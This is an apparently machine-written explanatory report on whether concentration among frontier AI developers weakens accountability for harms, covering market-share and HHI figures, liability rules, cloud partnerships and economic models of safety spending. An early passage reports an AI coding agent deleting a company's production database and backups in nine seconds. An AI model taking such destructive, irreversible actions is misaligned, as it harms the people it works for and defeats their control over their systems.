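# Market concentration among frontier AI developers and accountability for the harms of their products

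## The question and the concepts it needs

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Few companies do this, and as of December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google (Gemini). In mid-November these three held the top three places on an index of nine benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Meta follows, along with several Chinese developers of open-weight models, which are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In late October the best open-weight model scored 12 points below the leader on the same index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

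Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward concentration because of economies of scale and scope. Training a model has a large one-time cost, serving each additional customer costs comparatively little, and the same model can do many different jobs, so a developer with many customers has an advantage over one with few.

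If three or four companies supply most frontier AI, are they less accountable for the harm it does? People who study monopoly tend to think so. There is also a respectable case that a few large, visible firms are easier to hold to account than many small ones.

Three recent cases show the kinds of harm at issue. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group acting for families, announced three lawsuits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old user. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, an American software company, in nine seconds, according to the founder's account reported by ACS, the Australian Computer Society. The agent was Cursor, another company's product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database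 and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. In the third case, covered by Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a widow has told a federal court that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband.

All four lawsuits rest on allegations. The relevant fact here is each injured party's relationship to the product. The teenager used it. PocketOS ran its business on it and could switch to another supplier afterwards. The man in Florida, according to his widow, died because of someone else's use of it. His death is an example of third-party harm, which is harm to someone who neither bought nor used the product and so could not punish the seller by leaving.

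### Three channels of accountability

Accountability is a firm's expectation that it will have to disclose, stop, repair or pay for harm its products cause. Prevention depends on this expectation because a developer chooses its precautions before anyone knows whether there will be an accident. A precaution is anything the developer spends or forgoes to make harm less likely or less severe, such as more testing, a later release or leaving out a feature. The expectation can come from three sources: regulators, courts, and the firm's own commercial reasons to be careful.

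A regulator has to find out about a harm, order the firm to change something, and make disobeying worse for the firm than obeying. It has to succeed at all three. California now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and penalises those that do not, which helps with the first step. But *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a paper on AI governance, points out that the state created no new liability for harms that AI causes, so a person injured by a model has no new claim to bring against its developer.

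In court, enforcement depends on the injured person, who has to sue, prove the case and collect damages. What they have to prove depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. A victim suing under strict liability doesn't have to prove what a reasonable AI company would have done, but still has to show that the product caused the harm.

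OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss the claims in a suit over the Florida shooting, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument concerns what the company owed to strangers, so a court could accept it without considering how good the company's safeguards were. *The Conscience Fallacy* proposes shifting the burden of proof so that a developer that keeps its methods closed would have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm.

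Suppose another month of testing costs a developer $10 million and cuts the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing prevents $20 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. A developer that faces strict liability and expects to pay for the whole accident will do it. Now suppose victims manage to trace the harm to its source only one time in four. The developer's expected saving drops to $5 million, which is less than the testing costs. The saving is also $5 million if victims can always prove their case but the developer has only $500 million, because they cannot collect more than it has. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so the threat of damages deters it too little.

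A firm also has its own reasons to prevent accidents. Customers may leave after an accident, or a rival may advertise its better record. Reputation affects hiring and investment. An insurer may raise the premium or refuse cover. These incentives don't require a statute, and some work even where the developer's name stays out of the news. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a single AI provider that sells to competing businesses. In the model, the provider can gain from investing in safety even when accidents do not directly hurt its own reputation.

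Market power can weaken this channel. A firm has market power when it can keep prices high or quality low without losing most of its customers. Safety is one kind of quality, so a firm with market power can reduce it and keep most of its sales. Harm to third parties weakens the channel even without market power, because the people harmed are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this a market failure, in which the cost of developing a product leaves out part of its cost to society, and notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The report's example is a system that someone uses to make intimate images of another person without consent.

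### Why concentration might weaken accountability

The most common argument is that when there are only two or three suppliers, a customer who dislikes how one of them behaves has few alternatives, and the supplier knows it. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law review article that makes this case most fully, gives the hypothetical example of a cancer-diagnosis program that has taken over its market because it has data nobody else can get. Its owner could charge more and spend less on accuracy. Flaws would also spread further, because if every application of some type is built on the same one or two models, all of them inherit those models' mistakes.

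This argument applies only to users and business customers. The man in Florida had no exit to lose, so his position would have been the same with thirty chatbot companies as with three. Concentration can harm third parties like him only through its effects on regulators and courts, or on the incentives that rivalry creates.

Political influence is one such route. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* cites political science research on the outsized influence of companies, trade associations and the very rich, and expects an AI oligopoly to add to it. (An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must take the others' actions into account.) von Thun (2023), in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, argued more bluntly that the AI giants would use their money and perceived expertise to weaken the rules. This is usually called regulatory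 capture, the shaping of rules or their enforcement to suit the regulated firms instead of the public. A small number of companies can also agree on a common position more easily than a large number can.

Dependence also makes enforcement harder. If hospitals, ministries and armed forces run on one company's model, a regulator will hesitate to order it switched off, because that would hurt them as well as the company. According to the law review article, competitors also have private reasons not to sue one another, since one firm's application may depend on another's model, or its cloud service on another's chips.

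Fines can also look small relative to a company's revenue. A $1 million penalty is less than an hour of sales for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue. This problem comes from the company's size rather than from market concentration, because the same fine would matter just as little to a large company in a crowded market. A legislature can fix it by setting penalties as a share of revenue.

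### Why it might strengthen accountability

The same law review article also provides the best support for the opposite view. It says that antitrust agencies are short of resources and must bring a separate case against every offender, which is a reason to prefer few offenders. An agency with enough staff to assign ten specialists to each of three developers could not do the same for three hundred. The article also suggests using bottlenecks, the points in the supply chain that all users rely on. If the law made model providers or cloud providers liable for what others do with their systems, those providers would have to screen their customers. This works only while users have to go through a provider, because nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights once they are on thousands of private computers.

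Large firms can also pay damages. In the example above, the developer with $500 million skipped a test that a developer with $2 billion would have run. Splitting one rich company into ten poor ones could make each of them judgment-proof, so that victims with valid claims could collect nothing.

Harms should be easier to trace to the developer responsible when there are few developers, and traceability greatly strengthens the incentive to take care. I would not rely heavily on this argument.

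A supply chain can be long even when there are only a few developers at the top. PocketOS knew which model was involved and who had made it, but Cursor still stood between the two companies and made its own decisions about what the agent could access.

The last mechanism is the pressure to release quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that delaying a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. In the earlier example, a month of testing cost $10 million when customers were willing to wait. If a rival launches during that month and takes $30 million of business, the total cost is $40 million, and even a developer that expects to pay for every accident will skip the testing. With fewer rivals, the argument goes, a competitor is less likely to launch first, so every developer can take more care.

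Some critics of concentration accept part of this. In 2023, Riekeles and von Thun, writing for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, called for tough competition enforcement but conceded that training costs would limit the number of model providers even in a competitive market. They proposed unusually strict duties for the dominant providers, possibly including fiduciary duties, which bind a firm to act in other people's interest. If they are right about the costs, the realistic choice at the frontier is between three developers and perhaps eight, and a market of many small firms is not an option.

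### Few firms can still compete fiercely

A market with few firms can still have strong rivalry, though both sides often treat "few firms" and "weak rivalry" as the same thing. Frontier AI has few leading developers, but they compete hard on capability and price. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the Artificial Analysis index, and Google's best model scored 50 against the leader's 58. Three weeks later Google had a model at 61, its fourth in seven weeks, with prices per token (the unit of text by which developers charge) 25% below those of the Google model it narrowly outscored. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just priced its new flagship 20% below the previous one.

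By one measure of use, the market is not very concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms, and ranges from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, puts it near 1,150 for models on a single routing platform. This competition may not last. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes a race that looks competitive at first glance, while regulators worry about high switching costs and rising barriers to entry. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, sees a danger of monopoly or oligopoly in AI agents that act for consumers.

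The distinction matters because the mechanisms require different conditions. The argument about exits depends on weak rivalry, which lets a firm neglect customers who are stuck with it, while the argument about racing depends on rivalry strong enough that a firm must hurry or lose its customers. Anyone who makes both complaints about the same market at the same time needs to explain how both can be true.

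Buyers can see a model's price and capability but very little of how carefully its developer tested it. Firms may therefore compete hard on price and capability but hardly at all on safety, least of all on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers. The prospect of dominating the market can make this worse. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) describes developers who believe that the maker of the best model will capture most of the market, and who therefore have reasons to under-evaluate and under-report risks so they can release sooner. In this account, the damage comes from competition to dominate the market, before any firm has done so.

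A developer that fears losing ground by testing longer could ask its rivals to test longer too, but competition law makes that risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between separate firms that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. Agreements to fix prices or limit output are the clearest violations. Each developer may delay a model on its own, but a joint promise to delay can look like an agreement to limit output. AI companies have therefore called for an antitrust exemption, a law or waiver that would let competitors make agreements the ban might otherwise catch. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

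### What evidence could settle it

Market data can show how many developers there are, how often the lead changes and how fast prices fall, but not how much care developers take to prevent harm. Economic theory and mathematical models of AI races address care directly, but their conclusions depend on their assumptions, so it is useful to identify which assumptions would reverse the conclusion if changed.

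Only laboratory experiments let a researcher change the number of sellers or the liability rule, hold everything else constant, and observe what people do. But the participants are usually volunteers playing for small sums, a very different situation from that of a company deciding whether to hold back a flagship model. Older concentrated industries provide decades of real accidents, fines and lobbying to study, but their markets differ from AI and from one another in many ways at once.

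The most direct evidence is how AI developers deal with regulators, legislators and judges, and how well they keep their own safety promises. This evidence covers only a few years, and it has no comparison group because every frontier developer works in the same market. When a company drops a promise or escapes a fine, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had thirty rivals instead of three.

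## How concentrated frontier AI development is

How concentrated frontier AI looks depends on which market one measures. That market could be the models businesses pay to use, the assistants consumers use, all the models good enough for a given task, or the ability to train a new frontier model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in nearly all of these, but their order and the size of their lead vary widely.

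### Models that businesses pay for

The best-known figure is that three companies hold about 90% of the enterprise market. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, an annual report on business use of generative AI, put Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, a total of 88%. They work for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. They surveyed 495 US decision-makers about how much of their AI work ran on each model, then weighted the answers by company size and compared the results with published accounts.

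The 88% is a share of what companies spend on access to models through an API, the interface that lets one company's software call another company's model. Companies spent $12.5 billion on this access in 2025. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) applies the percentage to $37 billion, but that was the estimate for all business spending on generative AI, including applications and infrastructure. The three companies' share of everything businesses paid to deploy AI in 2025 was only 50%, according to the next edition of the same survey, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026).

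For September 2026, Menlo Ventures gives Anthropic 55% of API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 US decision-makers for it, as 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, reported for a Chinese business newspaper. Those shares give this HHI:

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% adds 25 points if one firm has all of it and almost nothing if many firms share it, so the HHI is between 4,067 and 4,092. The same calculation for 2025 gives between 2,770 and 2,914, so the index rose by more than 1,100 points in a year. Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies use that threshold to decide which mergers to presume harmful, and it is not illegal for a company to operate in a market above it.

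The HHI is lower if the market is defined as everything businesses spend on deploying AI, about $177 billion a year, which includes applications that other companies build on the leaders' models. The three companies receive 69% of this spending. If they divide that 69% in the same proportions as API spending, their market shares are about 40%, 22.5% and 6.5%. The HHI is then about 2,150, assuming many small firms share the rest. That is still above 1,800 but roughly half the first figure, which comes from the same survey.

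*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, put OpenAI's share of enterprise spending at about 56%. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so this survey, like the earlier investor's survey, ranked a company that the investor partly owns first. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reported the same 56% and added that chief information officers expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google. The expected 2026 shares give an HHI of at least 3,457. The two investors' surveys disagree about which company leads, but both show a highly concentrated market.

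The ranking changes again for particular products. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported on an August survey of the platforms businesses use to build AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Of the 162 businesses that named a main platform, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and only 11% Anthropic's. These three shares contribute about 1,770 points, so adding the smaller platforms puts this market at or somewhat above the threshold. Businesses spend $34 billion on programming tools, and two companies take 70% of it, according to Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. An equal split between the two would contribute 2,450 points, and the actual figure is higher because one of them is far ahead.

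### Assistants that consumers use

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) is a marketing firm's compilation of estimates by the web analytics company Similarweb. It gives ChatGPT 56.6% of October's visits to seven large assistants, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. Including the four smaller assistants, the HHI is 3,968. A year earlier it was about 5,580, because ChatGPT had 73.1% of visits. Concentration fell by about 1,600 points among consumer assistants while it rose by more than 1,100 points in API spending, and both markets ended up near 4,000.

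Other measures give very different results. Localogy's *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% As the AI Market Fragments* (2026) reports shares of active users, using data from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate of ChatGPT's share of web and app sessions. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) measures how often assistants refer people to other websites.

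| What the measure counts | Period (2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini | HHI, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | Mid-year | 46.4% | 27.7% | 3,026 |
| Web visits | October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 3,968 |
| Referrals to other websites | April | 76.85% | 9% | 5,987 |
| Web and app sessions | September | over 81% | not given | 6,561 |

Someone with three assistants on their phone counts as an active user of each, even if they open two of them only once a month. Session counts reflect how often people use each assistant, which is probably why ChatGPT's share of sessions is so much higher than its share of active users. Sessions are also the better guide to harm to users, because a person who confides in one assistant every day is mostly exposed to the risks of that assistant.

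All these figures are incomplete. Counts of web visits exclude much of Gemini's use on Android phones and most of Microsoft Copilot's use inside Windows. Momentic covers only seven products, leaving out Meta AI and the big Chinese assistants such as Doubao, so its figures overstate each product's share of worldwide use.

### All models good enough for the task

Many tasks do not need the best model. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A business that was satisfied with the best model in September could therefore run a comparable open-weight model on its own machines in December, or rent one from a hosting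 company.

Businesses use open models but spend little on them. In the year to September 2026, open models' share of the tokens used by US businesses rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%, according to 岳. Nearly all of the gap between use and spending comes from price. A million tokens cost $0.13 on average from an open model and about $0.70 from a closed one, so 19% of the tokens came to about 4% of the spending.

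An HHI based on tokens is therefore lower than one based on spending. Suppose that closed models' 81% of tokens and open models' 19% are each divided among developers in the same proportions as spending on those models. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, receives 61% of spending on open models, so it would have almost 12% of all tokens. The HHI would then be about 3,040 instead of 4,067. The figure near 1,150 in the previous section is much lower, but it came from a routing platform, a service that passes requests to many models. People who use such a service have chosen to shop around, so they are a poor sample of buyers in general.

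Accountability may not increase with the number of suppliers. For example, a person harmed through an open model may find that its developer is in another country and that the company hosting it had no part in training it.

### The ability to train at the frontier

Training costs and developers' ability to pay them are the useful evidence of how concentrated the capacity to train frontier models is, because market share doesn't measure that capacity. The largest one-time cost is pre-training, which produces the general model. Fine-tuning, which adapts it to a particular use, costs much less. Korinek and Vipra cited estimates of $100 million for training GPT-4 in 2022 and $630 million for Google's Gemini in 2023. To recover $630 million, a developer with 10 million customers would need $63 from each, while one with a billion would need 63 cents.

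About three quarters of Gemini's cost was computing power, and the rest was staff. Spending on computing for frontier models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years, and Korinek and Vipra thought a single model might cost more than $1 trillion before the end of the decade if that growth continued. Costs would reach that level only at the top of their range of growth rates. From roughly $470 million at the end of 2023, computing costs would rise in six years to about $78 billion if they grew 2.34 times a year, the bottom of the range, about $410 billion at the central rate of 3.09, and about $1.1 trillion at the top rate of 3.63. Very few companies could pay even $78 billion for one model.

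According to a Brookings commentary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the market an oligopoly and attributed this to the cost of developing models. The commentary also cites Apple, which had the money to build a frontier model but chose to use Google's.

Developers need chips and data, which money alone does not secure. In early 2024 Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for the graphics processors used in data centres. Google designs its own chips, but developers without their own depended on one supplier. Large technology companies also have an advantage in data because they own search engines, video sites and email services. Other developers are losing access to the open web. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software.

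They predicted from these costs that the market would have two tiers, with a few companies at the top that have some market power and strong competition among less capable models. In 2026, closed models cost more than five times as much per token as open ones, which fits that prediction. They also raised the more extreme possibility that if one developer built a model that could improve itself without human help, that developer's lead could grow until it had a monopoly.

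### Cloud partnerships and the competition authorities

Most developers rent computing power from cloud companies, some of which also invest in them. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud services, and Google was Anthropic's preferred supplier. These ties make it hard to count the competitors. In the 2023 figures they used, ChatGPT had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's products built on OpenAI's models had 30%, and Google had 7%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 2,470 if Microsoft and OpenAI are counted as separate firms, and 4,810 if they are counted as one.

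The FTC examined these deals in a January 2025 staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained equity, rights to a share of revenue, and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that other developers might struggle to get computing power and engineers, that OpenAI and Anthropic might find it expensive to switch clouds, and that the cloud companies might learn technical and commercial secrets unavailable to others. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

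In July 2024, the FTC, the US Department of Justice, the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority issued a joint statement on AI competition. They worried that a few companies might control scarce inputs such as chips and data, that large technology firms might extend their existing power into AI, and that partnerships might let those firms steer the market without buying other companies.

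Acting on these worries has been harder. The UK authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for merger review. That October, a new agreement between the two companies ended Microsoft's right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had begun a broad investigation of Microsoft that included its cloud and AI businesses. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation of Meta over terms that kept rival assistants off WhatsApp, and another of Google over its use of publishers' content for AI. These three investigations concern companies that were already powerful in a neighbouring market. None targets OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies with the most API revenue.

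The most far-reaching proposed remedy is separation, which forbids a company to own two layers of the supply chain. Korinek and Vipra describe a proposal to split cloud services from chip design, model development from cloud infrastructure, and Nvidia's chips from the software that programmers need to use them. A cloud company that owned no model would have no competitive reason to deny developers computing power. But separation can also raise prices, because each company in the chain adds its own profit margin. The law review article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* also proposes public options, or AI services that a government provides itself.

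Accountability rules can also affect concentration. Korinek and Vipra want AI products to meet the same liability and licensing rules as the human professionals they replace, but concede that this burden might leave the market with fewer firms. They leave it to antitrust authorities to offset that effect.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Model providers increasingly sell applications as well as models, which puts them in competition with businesses that depend on their models. Cursor, the coding tool in the PocketOS accident, was one of Anthropic's best customers when Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code. Brookings sees this as a conflict of interest, because a provider can give a rival worse access to its models or none.

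Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product without its approval. The company has acted on this policy several times. In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool ran on Claude, when OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access that August and blocked xAI's in January 2026. Google's and OpenAI's terms are narrower and forbid customers to use the services or their output to develop competing models.

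The spending data give the complaint some support. According to Menlo Ventures, sales of the model developers' own coding tools rose from $1 billion in 2025 to $24 billion in 2026, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. The independent companies' share of the market therefore fell from more than three quarters to less than a third, although Menlo presents their growth as good news for them. The figures don't show how much of the fall in share came from restricted access and how much from the developers having better products.

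A customer in this position is less free to hold its supplier to account. If Claude damages the data of a company that needs Claude for its own product, suing Anthropic may put that product at risk. Brookings thinks attempts to cut off customers may fail for now, because application developers can move to another leading model or to a cheap Chinese one. It still supports a ban on unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, which would let providers build their own applications but not favour them. This would probably require a new law in the United States, where even a monopolist's refusal to supply a competitor is not necessarily illegal. Korinek and Vipra make a similar proposal and compare it with the rules for electricity companies, which may not charge similar customers different prices for the same service.

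### How secure the leaders are

The ranking of the leading companies has changed quickly. In the 2023 spending data that Korinek and Vipra used, Anthropic was too small to have its own entry, and its best model came sixth of seven on the general-knowledge test in their comparison. Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's share of enterprise API spending rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27% between 2023 and 2025. Google's share rose from 7% to 21% over those two years, then fell to 9% in the newest figures. The HHI does not capture such changes in rank. The three companies contributed 2,693 points to it in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025, although the market had a different leader.

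Turnover was even faster among open models. At the end of 2025, Meta's Llama was the most widely used open model in large companies, and Chinese models made up about a tenth of open-model use. By September 2026, Chinese models accounted for 89% of spending on open models and Llama for 7%, according to 岳.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), an analysis of payments by businesses that use the spending platform Ramp, also found that the average price of a million tokens fell 21% in a single month. Part of that drop may reflect buyers moving to cheaper models, which would lower the average even if list prices stayed the same. The European think tank cep also found more competition than expected.

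Low prices today do not guarantee competition later. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value, not price* (2026) argues that Meta can sell its Muse Spark model near or below cost because it has advertising revenue, while a company that depends on model sales could not do so for long. Korinek and Vipra saw equally intense price competition in early 2024, when OpenAI and Google barely covered the cost of running their models. They saw little reason to worry about concentration if this competition lasted, but expected rising investment costs and the cost of switching suppliers to make it harder for others to compete.

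The important question for accountability is whether a dissatisfied customer can leave, and many customers already have a second supplier. In October 2026, 44.8% of businesses in the Ramp data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for AI at all. At least 28.6% therefore paid both, which is half of those that paid for AI. Another developer, SpaceXAI, which owns the Grok models, was paid by 6.3% of businesses, up 2.2 points in a month, and Kharazian expects it to make this a three-way race.

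The top 1% of these businesses supply 80% of the revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI get from the group, and most of that 1% are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. The median business spends about $16 per employee per month on AI. A large buyer that threatens to leave over a safety problem gives the developer a strong reason to fix it, but a small business making the same threat has little leverage.

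## What economic theory says about market power, liability and precaution

The threat of losing a large customer and the prospect of paying damages both affect a developer through its profits. Economists have modelled both since the 1970s, mostly with cars, medicines and household goods in mind. They start from a result that would make concentration irrelevant to safety if it held for AI.

Suppose a firm pays for all the harm its product causes and buys precaution unit by unit, like the blade guard on a power saw. Let c(x) be the cost of making one unit with precaution level x, and h(x) the expected harm from that unit. If the firm sells q units at price p, then

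profit = q × (p − c(x) − h(x))

Whatever quantity q it sells, the firm earns most by choosing the level of precaution x that minimizes c(x) + h(x), the cost of precaution plus the expected harm per unit. That choice is also best for society. A monopolist sells fewer units than competing firms would and charges more for them, but each unit is exactly as safe. For example, a filter that costs $1 per user and prevents $3 of expected harm per user is worth buying whether a developer has ten million users or a billion. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, a review of this literature by Daughety and Reinganum (2016), points out that competition authorities and courts could then each do their work without considering the other's.

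If the only victims are customers who know the risk, the result holds even without liability. They will pay h(x) less for the product, so the firm bears the harm through its price. Bystanders don't buy the product, so the harm to them doesn't lower its price, and without liability a firm in this model has no reason to spend anything on protecting them. *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) explains that under full liability it makes no difference whether the victims are customers or bystanders.

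### Safety as a cost per model

Much of a developer's safety work, such as safety training and testing, is done once per model and costs about the same whether ten million people or a billion use the model. A firm that is fully liable for harm therefore has more reason to spend on safety when it has more users, because the same spending prevents more of the harm it would have to pay for.

An invented example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose a single firm supplies everyone and spends F million dollars on safety, and total expected harm is 10,000/F million dollars, so doubling the spending halves the harm. A monopolist that pays for all the harm minimises F + 10,000/F, the sum of its safety spending and the expected harm. It therefore spends $100 million on safety, and $100 million of expected harm remains.

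If four fully liable firms instead split the same users equally, each causes harm of 2,500/F, so each spends √2,500 = $50 million and leaves harm of $50 million. Together they spend twice as much as the monopolist, yet total harm is also twice as high, at $200 million, because each firm pays separately for much the same work.

The monopolist does this well only if it expects to pay. If it expects to pay just a share s of the harm, it minimises F + sK/F and spends √(sK). At s = 1/4 it spends 50, and harm is 200 again, the same as with four fully liable firms. In general, n fully liable firms cause total harm of √(nK), and a monopolist that pays a share s causes √(K/s). The two are equal when

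s = 1/n

Competing firms may also pay for only part of the harm they cause, so the monopolist's share has to be compared with theirs. If each of four firms expects to pay for half of the harm it causes, a monopolist causes more harm than the four together only if it expects to pay for less than an eighth. Three to eight firms is a realistic range at the frontier. With full liability, three firms cause $173 million of harm in total and eight cause $283 million. Three firms cause more harm than eight only if the share they expect to pay is less than three eighths of the share that eight would expect to pay. Critics of concentration who accept this account of safety costs therefore have to show that concentration greatly weakens liability.

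The example leaves out a lot. It holds the use of AI constant, whereas a real monopolist would charge more, so people would use less AI and suffer less harm from it. Firms in the example gain no customers by making their products safer, and none is racing to release first. They also share no safety research. If the four could pool their work, they could spend $100 million in total and reduce harm to $100 million. The example also assumes that harm falls in the same proportion at every level of spending, and that one large failure at a single firm counts the same as four scattered failures that add up to the same amount. Finally, it takes s as given, while the real disagreement is about whether concentration lowers s.

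Daughety and Reinganum remove two of these simplifications. In their model, firms choose their safety spending before their output, and a safer product can take sales from a rival. Adding firms still makes each product less safe, because each firm sells less and so gains less from the same investment, but the chance to win customers from rivals offsets part of this effect. Their formulas allow a rough calculation for products that are perfect substitutes. Starting from the same level of safety, a little more safety spending brings each firm 89% of what it would bring a monopolist when there are two firms, 75% when there are three and about 40% when there are eight. With three firms, the figure would be 50% if they could not win each other's customers.

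If the number of firms stays the same, making their products more alike first lowers safety and then raises it. A firm can win few customers by being safer when products are very different, but many when they are close substitutes. With close substitutes, firms may even spend more on safety than is good for society, because a customer who switches firms is no gain overall. So the presence of many firms and strong rivalry between firms can have opposite effects on care.

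Firms can win customers this way only if buyers can see which product is safer, and buyers of AI can see little of that. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Baumann and Friehe in which neither customers nor rivals can observe a firm's safety spending, and firms therefore invest too little. A court could correct this by multiplying damages for the actual harm by 1 + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of firms. The multiplier is 1.25 for three firms and 1.11 for eight. On this account, damages should be somewhat higher in a concentrated market.

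A safer product sells more, and more use exposes more bystanders to harm. Liability for bystanders' injuries therefore encourages safety only if harm per use falls faster than use grows. If firms don't fully compensate bystanders, they take too little care even when they pay for precaution on each unit sold.

### What customers will pay for safety

When customers bear some of the harm themselves, safety is a feature they pay for, and a monopolist may supply the wrong amount of it. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence 1975) traces the problem to the limited information a single price carries about what customers value. Suppose three customers would pay $70, $65 and $60 for a product that sells at $60, and a safer version would be worth $20 more to the first, $10 more to the second and $2 more to the third. A seller that wants to keep all three can raise the price only to $62, for an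 extra $6 in revenue. If the improvement costs $15 in total, the seller won't make it, even though it is worth $32 to the customers.

How much the seller earns from the improvement depends on its value to the customer closest to leaving, and the seller can't tell from the price how much the other two value it. A monopolist can also gain more from an improvement than it is worth to customers. If the improvement were instead worth $5 to the customer closest to leaving and $2 to each of the others, the monopolist could raise the price by $5, to $65, and gain $15 from something worth $9. Whether an AI monopolist would offer too little safety or too much thus depends on who is closest to leaving, which could be casual users who care mainly about price or people who hesitate to use AI because they distrust it.

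To correct the error, a regulator would need to know what safety is worth to the average customer, which is hard to find out. Strict liability with full compensation avoids the problem, because customers who expect compensation no longer pay more for a safer product. Large business customers can negotiate their own contracts and say what safety is worth to them, so the distortion is probably worse for consumers and small businesses.

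A firm may also use its contracts to avoid liability. In *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, Hua and Spier (2020) study a product whose heaviest users gain the most from it and also have the most accidents. If heavy users still gain more than light users after accounting for accidents, the customers closest to leaving are light users, who would pay little for protection. The firm then disclaims liability and invests too little in safety, and legal intervention, such as product liability or limits on disclaimers, is needed to raise safety. If accidents more than cancel the heavy users' extra gains, the firm accepts liability voluntarily and invests the right amount. AI agents may fit the first case, because a business that gives an agent access to everything gains the most from it and has the most to lose.

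Polinsky and Rogerson (1983), in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, assume that customers underestimate a product's risk, and ask which liability rule is best as market power grows. Without market power, strict liability is best, because the firm pays for the harm and the customers' mistake doesn't matter. With some market power, strict liability still produces the right amount of care, but the firm sells too little, as monopolists do. Under negligence, the firm takes the care the law requires and owes nothing for the remaining harm. Customers bear that harm, underestimate it, and buy more than they would if they knew the risk. These extra purchases offset some of the monopolist's restriction of output, so negligence becomes the better rule once market power is large enough. If market power is larger still, having no liability may be best, because the gain from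 extra sales can outweigh the harm from too little care.

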